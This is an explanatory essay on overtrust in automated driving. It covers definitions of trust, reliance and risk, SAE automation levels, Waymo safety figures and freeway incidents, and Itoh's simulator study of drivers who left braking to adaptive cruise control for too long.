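# Overtrust in machines as a false estimate of risk: definitions and evidence from automated driving

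## What do trust, reliance and risk mean in an automated car?

Overtrust in automation is trust based on too low an estimate of the risk. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, wrote about it well before cars could steer themselves. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) describes pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Too little trust is also a problem, as when some paper mill operators rejected their automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

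Ordinary drivers now face the problem too. According to *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), the first approved car that lets its driver do something else for part of a journey dates from 2022. It was a Mercedes-Benz with a system called Drive Pilot. A driver using such a system on a motorway might watch a video on a tablet while the car steers and controls its speed. Onlookers can see only what she does, so although most would say that she trusts the car, they could be wrong.

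### Trust, reliance and risk

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone reach her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition fits the driver with the video. Her goal is to get home unhurt, but she cannot know how the car will respond to the next lorry that pulls out, and she may be hurt if it responds badly. Vulnerability is hard to create in a driving simulator, where nobody can get hurt. Ebinger and colleagues therefore told participants that half of their fee depended on how one of the drives went, although they then paid everyone in full.

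Reliance is behaviour. A driver relies on the car when she leaves the automation on, and relies on it more when she looks at a tablet instead of the road. Lee and See, drawing on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, connect trust to reliance through a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, the driver believes that the car has kept its lane all week, feels that it will get her home, intends to leave the automation on, and does so. Because trust is only one link in this chain, other factors can also affect her intention and behaviour.

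ISO 12100, a machinery safety standard that Ebinger and colleagues quote, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. A car that is equally likely to drift out of its lane in a traffic jam and at 130 km/h poses a smaller risk in the jam, because a crash there would be less severe. Perceived risk is what the driver believes or feels about the danger. Researchers have measured it by asking people how safe they feel, how much they worry and how likely they think an injury is, and a person's answers may not agree.

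The relation between perceived risk and trust is less settled. Lee and See list perceived risk as a separate attitude that, like trust, helps to form the intention to rely on a machine. Ebinger and colleagues expect higher risk to lower trust itself, and they tested this in a study very close to the running example. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving drove the same 33 km of simulated motorway twice, with YouTube on a tablet. On one drive the sun shone and the automation worked reliably. The other drive had heavy rain, poor visibility, four slight swerves towards the lane marking and the threat to the fee. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.72 on the sunny drive and 3.77 on the rainy one. Drivers took back control an average of 3.3 times in the rain, against 1.3 times in the sun, and spent 27% of the time looking at the video, against 42% in the sun.

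The drivers clearly reacted, but perhaps not to risk alone. A swerve raises the danger, but it is also evidence that the car steers poorly, and a driver could lose trust for that reason without thinking about harm. The order of the drives is a smaller concern. The sunny drive always came first, and since trust tends to grow with use, that order should have made the drop in trust smaller.

### Why a driver may rely on a car she distrusts

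Suppose the video is a training course that the driver must finish by morning. She has doubts about the car, but to meet the deadline she leaves the automation on and watches the screen. A colleague in an identical car trusts it completely but watches the road because screens make him carsick. An observer judging only by behaviour would misjudge how much each of them trusts the car. The sunny drive in the simulator was a milder version of the colleague's case, because trust was high but people still spent more than half of their time looking at the road and the driving task.

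Lee and See name several things besides trust that affect reliance, including workload, the time and effort needed to switch the automation on, and a person's confidence in their own skill. In an experiment they cite, errors by a navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident they could find their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

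Outside driving, workload has the best support as an influence on reliance. Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, gave participants a simulated military command task and varied how trustworthy the system was and how much they had to do. People who trusted the automation more used it more, but a heavy workload weakened this connection. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 US military aviators performing four simulated flight tasks at once. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor their stated trust in this system predicted their use of it, but a higher workload made them more likely to accept the automation when a prompt offered it. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust.

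Patton and Wickens (2024) found a similar result in a broader review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*. They collected the correlations that earlier studies had reported between trust and dependence, their word for reliance. Across people, the average correlation was quite low. Results from driving are mixed. Ebinger and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers who trusted the automation more watched the road less, and others that found no such pattern.

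The low average in Patton and Wickens' review is compatible with the simulated motorway experiment, where trust and reliance fell together. The average concerns differences between people, while the experiment compared the same drivers in sun and in rain. Rain can make every driver warier and more watchful, even if the most trusting of the forty drivers is not the one who looks longest at the video.

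### What the driver has to do

Whether a person in the driver's seat may watch a video depends on the car's level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that carmakers and regulators use, defines six levels by the roles of the person and the system.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
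|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Gives warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1: driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drive, and supervise constantly |
| 2: partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Drive, and supervise constantly |
| 3: conditional automation | Drives under set conditions | Take over on request |
| 4: high automation | Drives under set conditions | Nothing while the system drives |
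| 5: full automation | Drives under all conditions | Nothing while the system drives |

A driver may watch a video at Level 3 but not at Level 2. The chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) counts a person at Level 2 as driving even when her feet are off the pedals and she is not steering. Watching a video at Level 2 is therefore a breach of her duty, however well the car drives. At Level 3 she must drive when the car gives a takeover request, a signal to resume control. That obligation ends only at Level 4, according to SAE International (2022). NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, summarizes Level 2 in *Levels of Automation* as "you drive, you monitor", and says that at Level 3 the system drives while you stay available.

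A level belongs to the feature in use, so a single car can operate at several. It may offer Level 3 on the motorway and Level 2 on the road beyond. The driver's duty then changes when she leaves the motorway, even if her tablet is still in front of her. The levels also describe a person's job, regardless of how well she does it. SAE International gives the example of someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. That person is still the driver, but is neglecting the task.

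A Level 3 system can become unable to drive because it reaches a system limit or because it malfunctions. Its engineers design it for certain conditions, which may include the type of road, the speed and the weather. Standards call these conditions the operational design domain. A system limit is a situation outside the domain, such as roadworks the system was not designed to handle. A malfunction is a failure within the domain, such as a sensor failing on a clear, dry motorway. BSI (2023), the British standards body, lists leaving the domain and system failure as separate reasons why someone or something else may have to take over the driving. In the Level 3 division of roles reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the system checks for both and issues a takeover request in either case.

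FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a glossary of automated driving, says that the person at Level 3 is expected to respond to evident failures of the vehicle as well as to its requests to take over. If part of the suspension breaks and they can feel it through the seat, they have to act even if no signal sounds.

A driver can learn about a system's limits beforehand from the owner's manual, but she can't know when a sensor will fail. A month without trouble on one stretch of road gives her some evidence about malfunctions on that stretch, but almost none about limits she hasn't yet encountered.

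### How experience changes trust

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop. Experience with the car changes the driver's trust, trust changes how much she relies on the car, and her reliance affects what she can observe. A driver who distrusts the automation leaves it off, so she never sees how it steers and has no reason to change her mind. This is particularly a problem with machines that carry out actions, because a person can ignore a hazard warning and still check whether it was right, but she can judge automated steering only while the car is steering. Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow, as when one driver tries the system on the first day and comes to trust it, while another, only slightly warier, drives by hand and learns nothing about how it performs.

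The driver with the video has the opposite problem, because she has the automation on but sees little of what it does. She would notice a violent swerve, but not that the car had detected a lorry rather late. Lee and See note that people may check highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a perspective paper from several universities and the carmaker BMW, treats activities such as watching videos as a possible barrier to learning how far to trust a car. Drivers are best placed to learn this if they leave the automation on and watch the road.

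Trust also takes time to change. Lee and See report an analysis of people running a simulated industrial process, in which a first-order differential equation could account for how trust changed. The simplest such equation is dT/dt = (E − T)/τ, where T is the person's trust and E is the level of trust that her current experience would support. Trust moves towards E quickly when the gap is wide and more slowly as it closes, and the time constant τ determines how fast it moves overall. The fitted model explained between 60% and 86% of the variation in the operators' reliance. Drivers may well have different time constants from plant operators, but the lag still matters on a road because conditions there can change within seconds.

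*Trust in automated vehicles* proposes measuring a driver's experience by the number of different situations in which they have been able to judge the car, rather than by distance driven. By this count, someone who has taken the same wide motorway bend five hundred times has met one situation. The paper draws on a road study in which 15 people new to adaptive cruise control read the manual and then drove a fixed route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first session and levelled off after the fifth. Meanwhile, limitations they had read about in the manual but never met on the road dropped out of their mental models, meaning their understanding of what the system does and where it stops working.

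Those drivers must have had some trust in the system before they first switched it on. Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, which many driving researchers use, separates trust into layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Initial learned trust comes from what a driver has read or heard about the particular system, perhaps in the manual or from a neighbour who owns the same car. Dynamic learned trust is the general view of the system she forms once she starts using it, and it shifts gradually with experience. Situational trust is her trust at one moment, such as when the car is overtaking a lorry in the rain. The drop in trust that Ebinger and colleagues recorded between the sunny and rainy drives was mostly situational, since they asked people how much they trusted the system "at the moment".

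*Trust in automated vehicles* argues that researchers confuse two of the layers, situational and learned trust, and proposes a simpler division between the expectations a driver brings to the car and the adjustments she makes while using it. Under either scheme, a driver can have great trust in her car overall without trusting it at all to handle the bend ahead.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See plot trust against the machine's trustworthiness and draw calibration as a diagonal line, so calibrated trust may be high or low. High trust in a car that hardly ever fails on a dry motorway is well calibrated, and so is low trust in the same car in fog that obscures its sensors' view. They add that good trust should have resolution, which means it changes about as much as the machine's capability does, and specificity, which means it applies to a particular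 function at a particular time. A driver who has one fixed level of trust for the whole car may be right on average but badly wrong in rain.

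## What turns trust into overtrust?

By Lee and See's definition, a driver overtrusts her car when her trust exceeds what the car can do. Researchers who study robots have tended to define overtrust instead as a mistake about risk. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) quotes the best-known definition of this kind, from a 2018 article by Wagner, Borenstein and Howard. On this view, a person overtrusts a robot when she misunderstands the risk of an action because she underestimates the chance that the robot will make a mistake, the loss if it does, or both.

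The two definitions classify most drivers the same way. If the car misses stopped vehicles more often than the driver thinks, she underestimates the chance of a mistake and trusts the car beyond its capability. The definitions differ when a driver misjudges only how severe the consequences would be. Suppose she knows exactly how often her car drifts out of its lane, but thinks a drift at 130 km/h would only scrape a door. Her view of the car's capability is accurate, so it is hard to say that she trusts it beyond that capability. She still overtrusts it under the 2018 definition, because she is running a much bigger risk than she thinks.

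*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues, 2016), which tested whether people would follow a robot guide during a simulated fire, uses a third definition. People overtrust when they "accept too much risk" because they think that whatever they trust lowers it. A person must therefore take the risk as well as misjudge it. The carsick colleague, who trusts his car completely but keeps his eyes on the road, takes no extra risk and so does not overtrust it. He may well overtrust it by the other two definitions, and if a travel-sickness pill let him look away from the road, he could overtrust it by this one too.

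Wagner also defines trust itself as a belief that the other party will act to reduce one's risk when one has something at stake. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2019) build a framework around risk with tools inspired by game theory, and report that their experiments partly support and partly conflict with it. Lee and See call trust an attitude. The two views are compatible if the attitude rests on beliefs about risk, because overly optimistic beliefs would then make the attitude too favourable.

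### An example with invented numbers

A driver is using a Level 2 system on a motorway where traffic sometimes stops. She believes that the car fails to detect a stopped vehicle once in 10,000 encounters, and that such a miss would cost 20,000 euros in damage and injuries. The car actually misses one in 1,000, and a miss costs 200,000 euros. These numbers are invented. For simplicity, assume that she always brakes in time if she is watching the road and never does if she is looking at her tablet.

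Her expected loss from looking away is then the chance of a miss multiplied by its cost. Looking away is worth 10 euros to her at each encounter.

| Her beliefs | Chance of a miss | Cost of a miss (euros) | Expected loss (euros) | Net value of looking away (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 | +8 |
| With the chance corrected | 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 | −10 |
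| With the cost corrected | 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 | 20 | −10 |
| With both corrected | 1 in 1,000 | 200,000 | 200 | −190 |

Correcting either belief is enough to change the driver's mind. Her errors multiply, so two tenfold underestimates make her estimate of the risk a hundred times too low. If she learned only how often the car fails, her estimate would still be ten times too low.

The cost of a miss also determines how reliable the car has to be. If a miss cost 20,000 euros, looking away would be worthwhile as long as the car missed fewer than one in 2,000 stopped vehicles. If a miss cost 200,000 euros, the limit would be one in 20,000, and the car would not meet it even if it were as reliable as she believes.

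Correcting one of her mistaken beliefs does not always change her choice. If looking away were worth 50 euros to her, she would stop only after both corrections. If it were worth 1 euro, she would watch the road even with her mistaken beliefs, so she would overtrust the car without doing anything unsafe.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose she thinks the car misses one stopped vehicle in 100, which is too pessimistic, but still puts the cost at 20,000 euros. Her expected loss is then 200 euros, which is correct. Read literally, the 2018 definition says she overtrusts the car, since she underestimates the cost. But she has the overall risk right and will choose accordingly, so it seems better to judge her by the product of probability and cost than by either one alone.

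The assumption that she never brakes in time while looking at her tablet is too strict, since drivers sometimes glance up at the right moment. In *Trust in automated vehicles*, perceived behavioural control over automation includes a driver's belief that she can regain control and cope if the automation fails. A driver may know the car's miss rate exactly and still underestimate the risk because she overrates her own reactions. The 2018 definition can cover this case, because she expects to avert most of the loss, but a more accurate description of the car would not correct her mistake about herself.

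### High trust, low trust and driverless taxis

High trust is not overtrust if the machine's reliability justifies it. If the car in the example missed only one stopped vehicle in ten million, the expected loss would be 0.02 euros even at the higher cost, and the driver could rightly be almost certain of the car. Low trust can still be too high. Suppose a driver expects the automated steering to fail on one snowy bend in five. She would rate it poorly on any trust questionnaire, but if it fails on half of such bends, she overtrusts it.

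Driverless taxis show how much the right level of trust can vary within a single machine. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's comparison of its cars with human drivers. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse.

A percentage like this compares two risks without giving the size of either. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) gives absolute rates for Phoenix of 0.58 crashes with injuries per million miles for Waymo and 1.98 for the human benchmark. On a five-mile trip, the chance of being in such a crash is therefore about one in 345,000 with Waymo and one in 101,000 with an average driver. A passenger has good reason to trust the taxi more than an average driver on such a trip.

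Waymo's driverless cars have had trouble with roadworks on freeways. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the department barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Sataua notes that Waymo had already paused these rides in May after similar incidents, made corrections and gradually resumed them from late July.

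Waymo also issued two software recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police hand signals. They covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem when it announced the recalls on 20 November.

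The crash figures and the ban are consistent. The figures are an average over hundreds of millions of miles, of which roadworks can make up only a small part. Waymo also reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so those incidents would not appear in a count of injury crashes, even though a car entering a closed lane could hit a worker. A passenger's trust in the taxi could therefore be justified on an ordinary street but too high when the car approaches a closed lane.

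Even a division between streets and freeways is too coarse. The Straits Times also reports that American regulators are investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, and that most of those violations happened after the company said it had deployed a fix. A passenger who trusted the car around school buses because she had heard about the fix would have had a sensible reason, but would still have trusted it too much.

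Unlike the driver with the tablet, these passengers have nothing to supervise. *Trust in automated vehicles* concludes that overtrust is less of a concern at Levels 4 and 5, where the main risk may be the less serious one that people trust the cars too little to use them. One persuasive reason is that passengers at these levels never get takeover requests, so they can't miss one.

The paper also considers trust less likely to exceed the system's capabilities at these levels, but the Waymo case gives some cause to doubt this. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that people get into such a car and "expect it to work perfectly". He added that remote staff sometimes have to help the cars, and that companies would earn more trust by being open about such limitations. If he is right, overtrust may be common among passengers but harm them in fewer ways. They still decide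 whether to get in, wear a seat belt or send a child alone.

### How overtrust differs from related problems

Itoh says in *Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems* that researchers have not established how to design driver assistance that prevents overtrust. This is difficult partly because the same dangerous behaviour can have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

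**Overreliance** is the concept closest to overtrust. Inagaki and Itoh (2013), like Inagaki's earlier *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (2011), separate the two by distinguishing how a driver diagnoses a situation from how she chooses an action. Overtrust is the incorrect conclusion that a system is trustworthy, and overreliance is the incorrect decision to rely on the system because of that conclusion. A driver may overtrust a system without overrelying on it, because her decision also depends on what she gains by relying on it and whether she would have time to intervene.

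Inagaki expects that even a driver who overtrusts automatic emergency braking would not over-rely on it, because it acts for only a few seconds. That is too short for her to do anything useful with the attention she saves, or to step in if the braking goes wrong. Adaptive cruise control, by contrast, works for long stretches, so a driver who leaves the speed to it can relax or concentrate on finding her way, and she can usually override it if she dislikes what it does.

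That seems right for the few seconds of braking but less so for the rest of the journey. A driver who believes the brakes will always save her can look at her phone for an hour, so she benefits from her belief long before the system acts. According to Inagaki, Japanese regulators feared that drivers would stop paying attention if a system performed every safety action for them, and this concern was behind the decision to design emergency braking to reduce the damage from collisions rather than to avoid them.

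His definition also implies that people over-rely on a machine only if they overtrust it. But by any ordinary standard, the driver with the deadline over-relies on her car even though she distrusts it.

**Complacency** is a lack of vigilance. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes overtrust as more active than complacency, because the person assumes that the system can do more than it can. After three hours on an empty motorway, a driver may stop checking the road even though she could accurately list the car's limits. A new owner may do the opposite, watching the car's every move out of curiosity while believing that it cannot fail.

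**Automation bias** has no settled meaning. Ullrich and colleagues use the term for people's tendency to defer to automated technology when they have conflicting information, and they describe excessive trust in intelligent machines as a more extreme version of it. Aroyo and colleagues use it for thinking that technology is more capable than it is, which is hard to distinguish from overtrust. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* applies it to people who rely too much on AI systems, with consequences that range from false legal accusations to deaths. Ullrich and colleagues' narrower meaning is the most useful for research on driving, because an observer can look for it. In this sense, a driver shows automation bias if she sees brake lights ahead but believes the car's display when it shows a clear lane.

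Aroyo and colleagues describe **misuse** as inappropriate use of automation that results from false beliefs, and they place overtrust within this broader topic. In everyday speech, though, people can misuse a machine without any false belief. For example, some Level 2 cars check for hands on the steering wheel, and a driver who hangs a weight on the wheel to fool the sensor may know that the car needs supervision.

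That driver may be **knowingly accepting a risk**. Suppose the driver in the invented example learns the true figures and correctly puts her expected loss at 200 euros, but an urgent message makes looking away worth 300. She looks away without misjudging the risk. She may be reckless, particularly as other people would bear part of the loss from a crash, but she does not overtrust the car. Inagaki (2018), in *信頼・不信・過信* ("Trust, Distrust, Overtrust"), excludes such cases by defining overtrust as a wrong judgement that a person makes without noticing that the situation does not warrant trust. Better information could help a driver who misjudges the risk, but this driver already has it, and only something like a fine or a camera that detects where she is looking is likely to change her behaviour.

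### Can a person overtrust without estimating anything?

Hardly any drivers have explicitly estimated the chance that their car will fail to detect a stopped vehicle, so if overtrust required such an estimate, almost no drivers would overtrust their cars.

Ullrich and colleagues point out that people buy bread, take medicine and board aeroplanes without reflecting on whether they trust anyone, and that some use of machines may be "mindless" too. A driver who has grown used to a red warning light may carry on without asking whether the car is still reliable. In their experiment, participants imagined going on safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between an excursion and a dull drive to check on the robot. The researchers treated leaving the robot unchecked as a sign of trust, but acknowledged that other influences could affect the choice.

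One of those influences is wishful thinking. A participant who wants to go on the excursion may persuade himself that the robot is completely reliable, so that his belief follows from his choice. The driver with the tablet could do the same. Her trust would still be overtrust under the risk-based definition, which covers any underestimate of risk, whatever its source. But accurate figures might have little effect on her, because she has a motive to explain them away.

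Ullrich and colleagues propose applying "overtrust" to every case in which people use a technology beyond the limits of its capability or reliability. This makes overtrust much easier to observe, since researchers no longer need to know what anyone believes. But the term then also covers the driver with the deadline, who distrusts her car, and the driver with the urgent message, who knows the risk exactly. A designer could not learn from counting such cases whether clearer information would help.

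A middle position is to accept estimates that a person has never put into words. If a driver would be astonished to learn that her car misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000, and would then put the tablet away, she had been assuming a lower risk. It is reasonable to say that she underestimated the risk, even though she never calculated it. If she would shrug and carry on out of habit, she is better described as complacent or as accepting the risk. Researchers can partly test this by giving people the correct figures and seeing whether they are surprised and change what they do, although a driver's surprise in an interview may be a poor guide to what she assumed on the road.

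### Who knows the true risk?

Nobody has a table of the true risks on real roads, as there was in the invented example, and even a broad average is difficult to establish. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the researchers began with 736 crashes that companies had reported for automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, then judged which of the others a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 qualified. Waymo was the only company that had volunteered its mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a meaningful crash rate for any other company.

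In one study, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was too small to be reliable. It is not obvious which of these figures a passenger in Austin should use to estimate their risk.

A finer breakdown would help her only if it matched the risks that concern her. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that dashboards of combined safety figures can give too little weight to rare situations and minor incidents. Another problem, Reimer says in his interview with Sataua, is that Waymo keeps changing its vehicles and software, so the car that picks up a passenger today may not behave like the cars that drove many of the recorded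 miles.

Judging that a driver's estimate of risk is too low also requires deciding what counts as one situation, because any failure rate depends on which cases are grouped together. *Trust in automated vehicles* observes that engineers can define a situation fairly easily by the range of the sensors and how often they update, but that researchers have not agreed on what a situation is for the person in the car. A driver may see two motorway exits as the same, while the car can handle only one of them because the lane markings at the other are faded.

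The same paper distinguishes calibration in theory, which would be an objective measurement of the balance between trust and capability, from calibration in practice, an assessment of that balance. Researchers seldom quantify the balance. They might judge a driver well calibrated because she gets ready to drive just before she expects a takeover request, or poorly calibrated because she distrusts a car that drives safely and obeys the law. The paper defends such assessments, arguing that they reveal more about how, when and why people use automation than an objective measurement would.

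A rough lower limit on the true risk is often enough to identify overtrust, because an observer needs to show only that the risk is higher than the driver's estimate. Someone who believes that her Level 2 car will stop for every stationary vehicle is wrong whether it misses one in 1,000 or one in 50,000. Overtrust is much harder to judge when the estimate is close to the truth, as it may be for a regular Waymo passenger who has read the safety figures. Two competent researchers could disagree about whether she overtrusts the car, just because they group its journeys differently.

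## How do drivers come to underestimate the risk?

A driver usually judges how often her car fails from what it has done so far, not from a published failure rate, and most of what it has done was easy. Itoh developed a mathematical model of the mistakes that can result, then looked for them in a driving simulator.

### Itoh's model

The model starts with the machine's trustworthiness. Itoh takes all the situations that the engineers designed the system to handle and gives each one two probabilities: that it will occur, and that the system will succeed if it does. Trustworthiness is the sum of their products:

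trustworthiness = Σ P(success in situation *i*) × P(situation *i*)

His example is an adaptive cruise control system that can brake at up to 0.25 G, slowing the car by about 9 km/h every second. The system always succeeds when light or moderate braking is enough, but it fails one time in ten when harder braking is needed.

| Braking needed | Chance that the situation occurs | Chance of success | Product |
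|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 G | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 G | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 to 0.25 G | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.98 |

The table leaves out situations that need more than 0.25 G because nobody designed the system for them. A system could therefore score a perfect 1 and still let the car hit a lorry that brakes hard.

Trust is the driver's own estimate of this sum, based on the situations in which she thinks the system may work, how often she expects each to occur and how likely she thinks the system is to succeed in each. Suppose she thinks it can brake at up to about 0.2 G. She expects 0.1 G to be enough in 60% of cases and the other 40% to need between 0.1 and 0.2 G. The system has always worked in her experience, so she puts its chance of success at 1 in both groups of cases, and her trust is 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.

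Her trust is higher than the system's trustworthiness of 0.98, but Itoh does not consider this overtrust. The two totals cover different situations. If the system fails only when it has to brake at close to 0.25 G, she is right about everything she expects of it, because she never expects it to brake that hard. But if some of the failures happened at 0.18 G, her complete confidence would be a mistake.

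Comparing totals can also hide overtrust. Imagine another driver who thinks that the system succeeds nine times in ten at everything, including emergency braking at 0.35 G. Her trust is only 0.9, yet she expects it to do something it can never do. Itoh therefore compares the parts of the two sums, and says that a driver overtrusts the system if she makes at least one of these mistakes:

- She overrates its reliability in situations that its engineers designed it for.
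- She expects it to work in situations beyond that range, such as when the car needs to brake harder than the system can.
- She misunderstands its function, for example by expecting it to brake for a queue that is already stationary when it can only follow moving vehicles.

Itoh says little about drivers overrating a system's reliability. He argues that a well-made system in principle always succeeds within its design range, and that if it doesn't, the main task is to improve it. But *Trust in automated vehicles* describes perfect reliability as unfeasible in complex automation, so drivers will always have some malfunctions to watch for.

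Drivers can easily make mistakes about function because a system's limits can look arbitrary to them. The cruise control systems that Itoh describes ignored stationary objects because their laser sensors could not distinguish the back of a stopped car from a reflector on a guardrail. Such a system would slow smoothly behind a lorry braking to a halt, but would not react to the same lorry if it had already stopped when it came into view.

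Drivers may also underestimate the risk before they have any experience with the system. Ullrich and colleagues describe a Tesla driver in China who hit a parked car while not concentrating on the traffic. Tesla's promotion had led him to believe he had bought a self-driving car. Other customers there reported that sales staff had taken their hands off the wheel to show what the car could do.

Itoh doubts whether people's overall trust follows his formula, since the probabilities they hold may not add up properly. His model also covers only the chance of success, while a driver can underestimate a risk by misjudging how bad a failure would be. According to *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), a study of real-world videos, drivers tend to judge risk by how dangerous an accident would be rather than by how likely it is, and so may not intervene when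 the outcome looks mild. Such a driver could know all of her car's limits and still tolerate frequent failures that she wrongly considers harmless.

### From gentle braking to hard braking

In Itoh's experiment, 12 drivers aged 26 to 55 used a simulator on four days. He asked them to drive safely and to use the adaptive cruise control as much as possible. They knew its braking had a limit but not what the limit was, and he told them nothing about how it would respond to stationary vehicles. Every trial ended at the back of a traffic jam.

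Each driver completed 70 trials, most of them easy. In 37 trials, the vehicle ahead slowed from 100 km/h at 0.1 G, and in another 18 it slowed at 0.2 G, which was close to the most the system could handle. It braked at 0.35 G in only seven. A vehicle braking at that rate from 100 km/h stops in about 112 metres, whereas a car limited to 0.25 G needs about 157 metres, so the driver had to step in. In three other trials, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary queue. That vehicle had been travelling at 50 km/h in two of these trials and at 100 km/h in the third, which was the final trial of the experiment.

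Of the 12 drivers, three crashed once each in the 84 hard-braking trials, and a fourth was the only one to crash into the stationary queue in the final trial. Nobody crashed in the 24 trials in which the vehicle ahead had been travelling at 50 km/h. Video recordings showed that all four drivers who crashed were looking ahead and were neither drowsy nor distracted. They crashed because they left the braking to the car for too long.

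Drivers seem to have learned during the easy trials to wait before braking. Over the four days, most drivers let the system do more and more of the gentle braking before they pressed the pedal. The three who crashed in hard-braking trials had also braked later than the others in the trials at 0.1 G and 0.2 G. The timing of drivers' braking in a hard-braking trial had a correlation of 0.54 with their timing in the previous trial at 0.2 G. Two drivers never got used to waiting and braked as soon as they noticed the vehicle ahead slowing down, and neither crashed.

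Itoh calls the spread of expectations from one situation to another a ripple effect. Each time the system succeeds at gentle braking, the driver reasonably raises her estimate of the chance that it will do so again. But she also raises her estimate for hard braking, about which she has learned almost nothing.

The driver who hit the queue had a similar history. In almost all the trials at 0.1 G, this driver let the system brake until it switched itself off at 5 km/h. They also braked later and later in the hard-braking trials, but never had a crash or near miss there that might have warned them. They said in an interview afterwards that they had expected the system to slow the car to some extent. Itoh suspects that they expected it to work for a stopped vehicle because they had so often seen it work for one that was stopping. He classes this as a mistake about the system's function, although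 the belief that "it will slow down to some extent" could equally be a mistake about how well it brakes.

The three drivers who had already crashed braked early at the queue. Itoh thinks they might have hit the queue too if they had reached it before their crashes.

The evidence for a ripple effect is suggestive but weak. Some people may brake late in every situation, which would produce the same correlation without any learning. The tests comparing drivers who crashed with those who didn't treated hundreds of trials by a few people as separate observations, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Four crashes are also too few to show how common the problem is. Itoh acknowledges that he has not verified the effect quantitatively. He also left out the alert that a real car might give when it reaches maximum braking, because he didn't want drivers simply to react to it. He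 therefore says it is unclear whether the same overtrust occurs on real roads.

Itoh compares the ripple effect to a supervisor giving a new employee a harder task after they do an easy one well. This makes sense with people, because their skills develop with practice, but a cruise control system doesn't get better at hard braking by braking gently. Software updates do sometimes improve modern cars, though drivers may not know what has changed. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an interview study of people who use Tesla's FSD (Full Self-Driving), one driver described having to relearn what the system could and couldn't do after each update.

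*Trust in automated vehicles* notes that experience can also help drivers make more reliable inferences about situations they have not met. A car that brakes well at 0.15 G will probably brake well at 0.16 G. Extrapolation becomes dangerous when the car has a limit that the driver can't foresee. For example, a driver can't tell from the car's behaviour at 0.2 G that its braking stops increasing at 0.25 G.

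Drivers might also carry expectations from one of a car's abilities to a quite different one. Some cars now talk to their drivers and give advice, and a driver who finds the advice good may expect the car to drive well too. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) leaves open whether experience with one capability gives people accurate or misplaced expectations about another. It proposes testing this by varying the quality of a car's advice and driving separately.

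### How much does a clean record prove?

Even in familiar situations, a driver can learn little about rare failures from the car's successes. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a car misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000. The chance that a driver will meet 500 stopped vehicles without a miss is 0.999^500, or about 61%. Most drivers with this much experience would therefore never have seen the car miss one, while the rest would have had at least one crash or bad fright. A driver would need about 3,000 encounters without a miss before she could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000.

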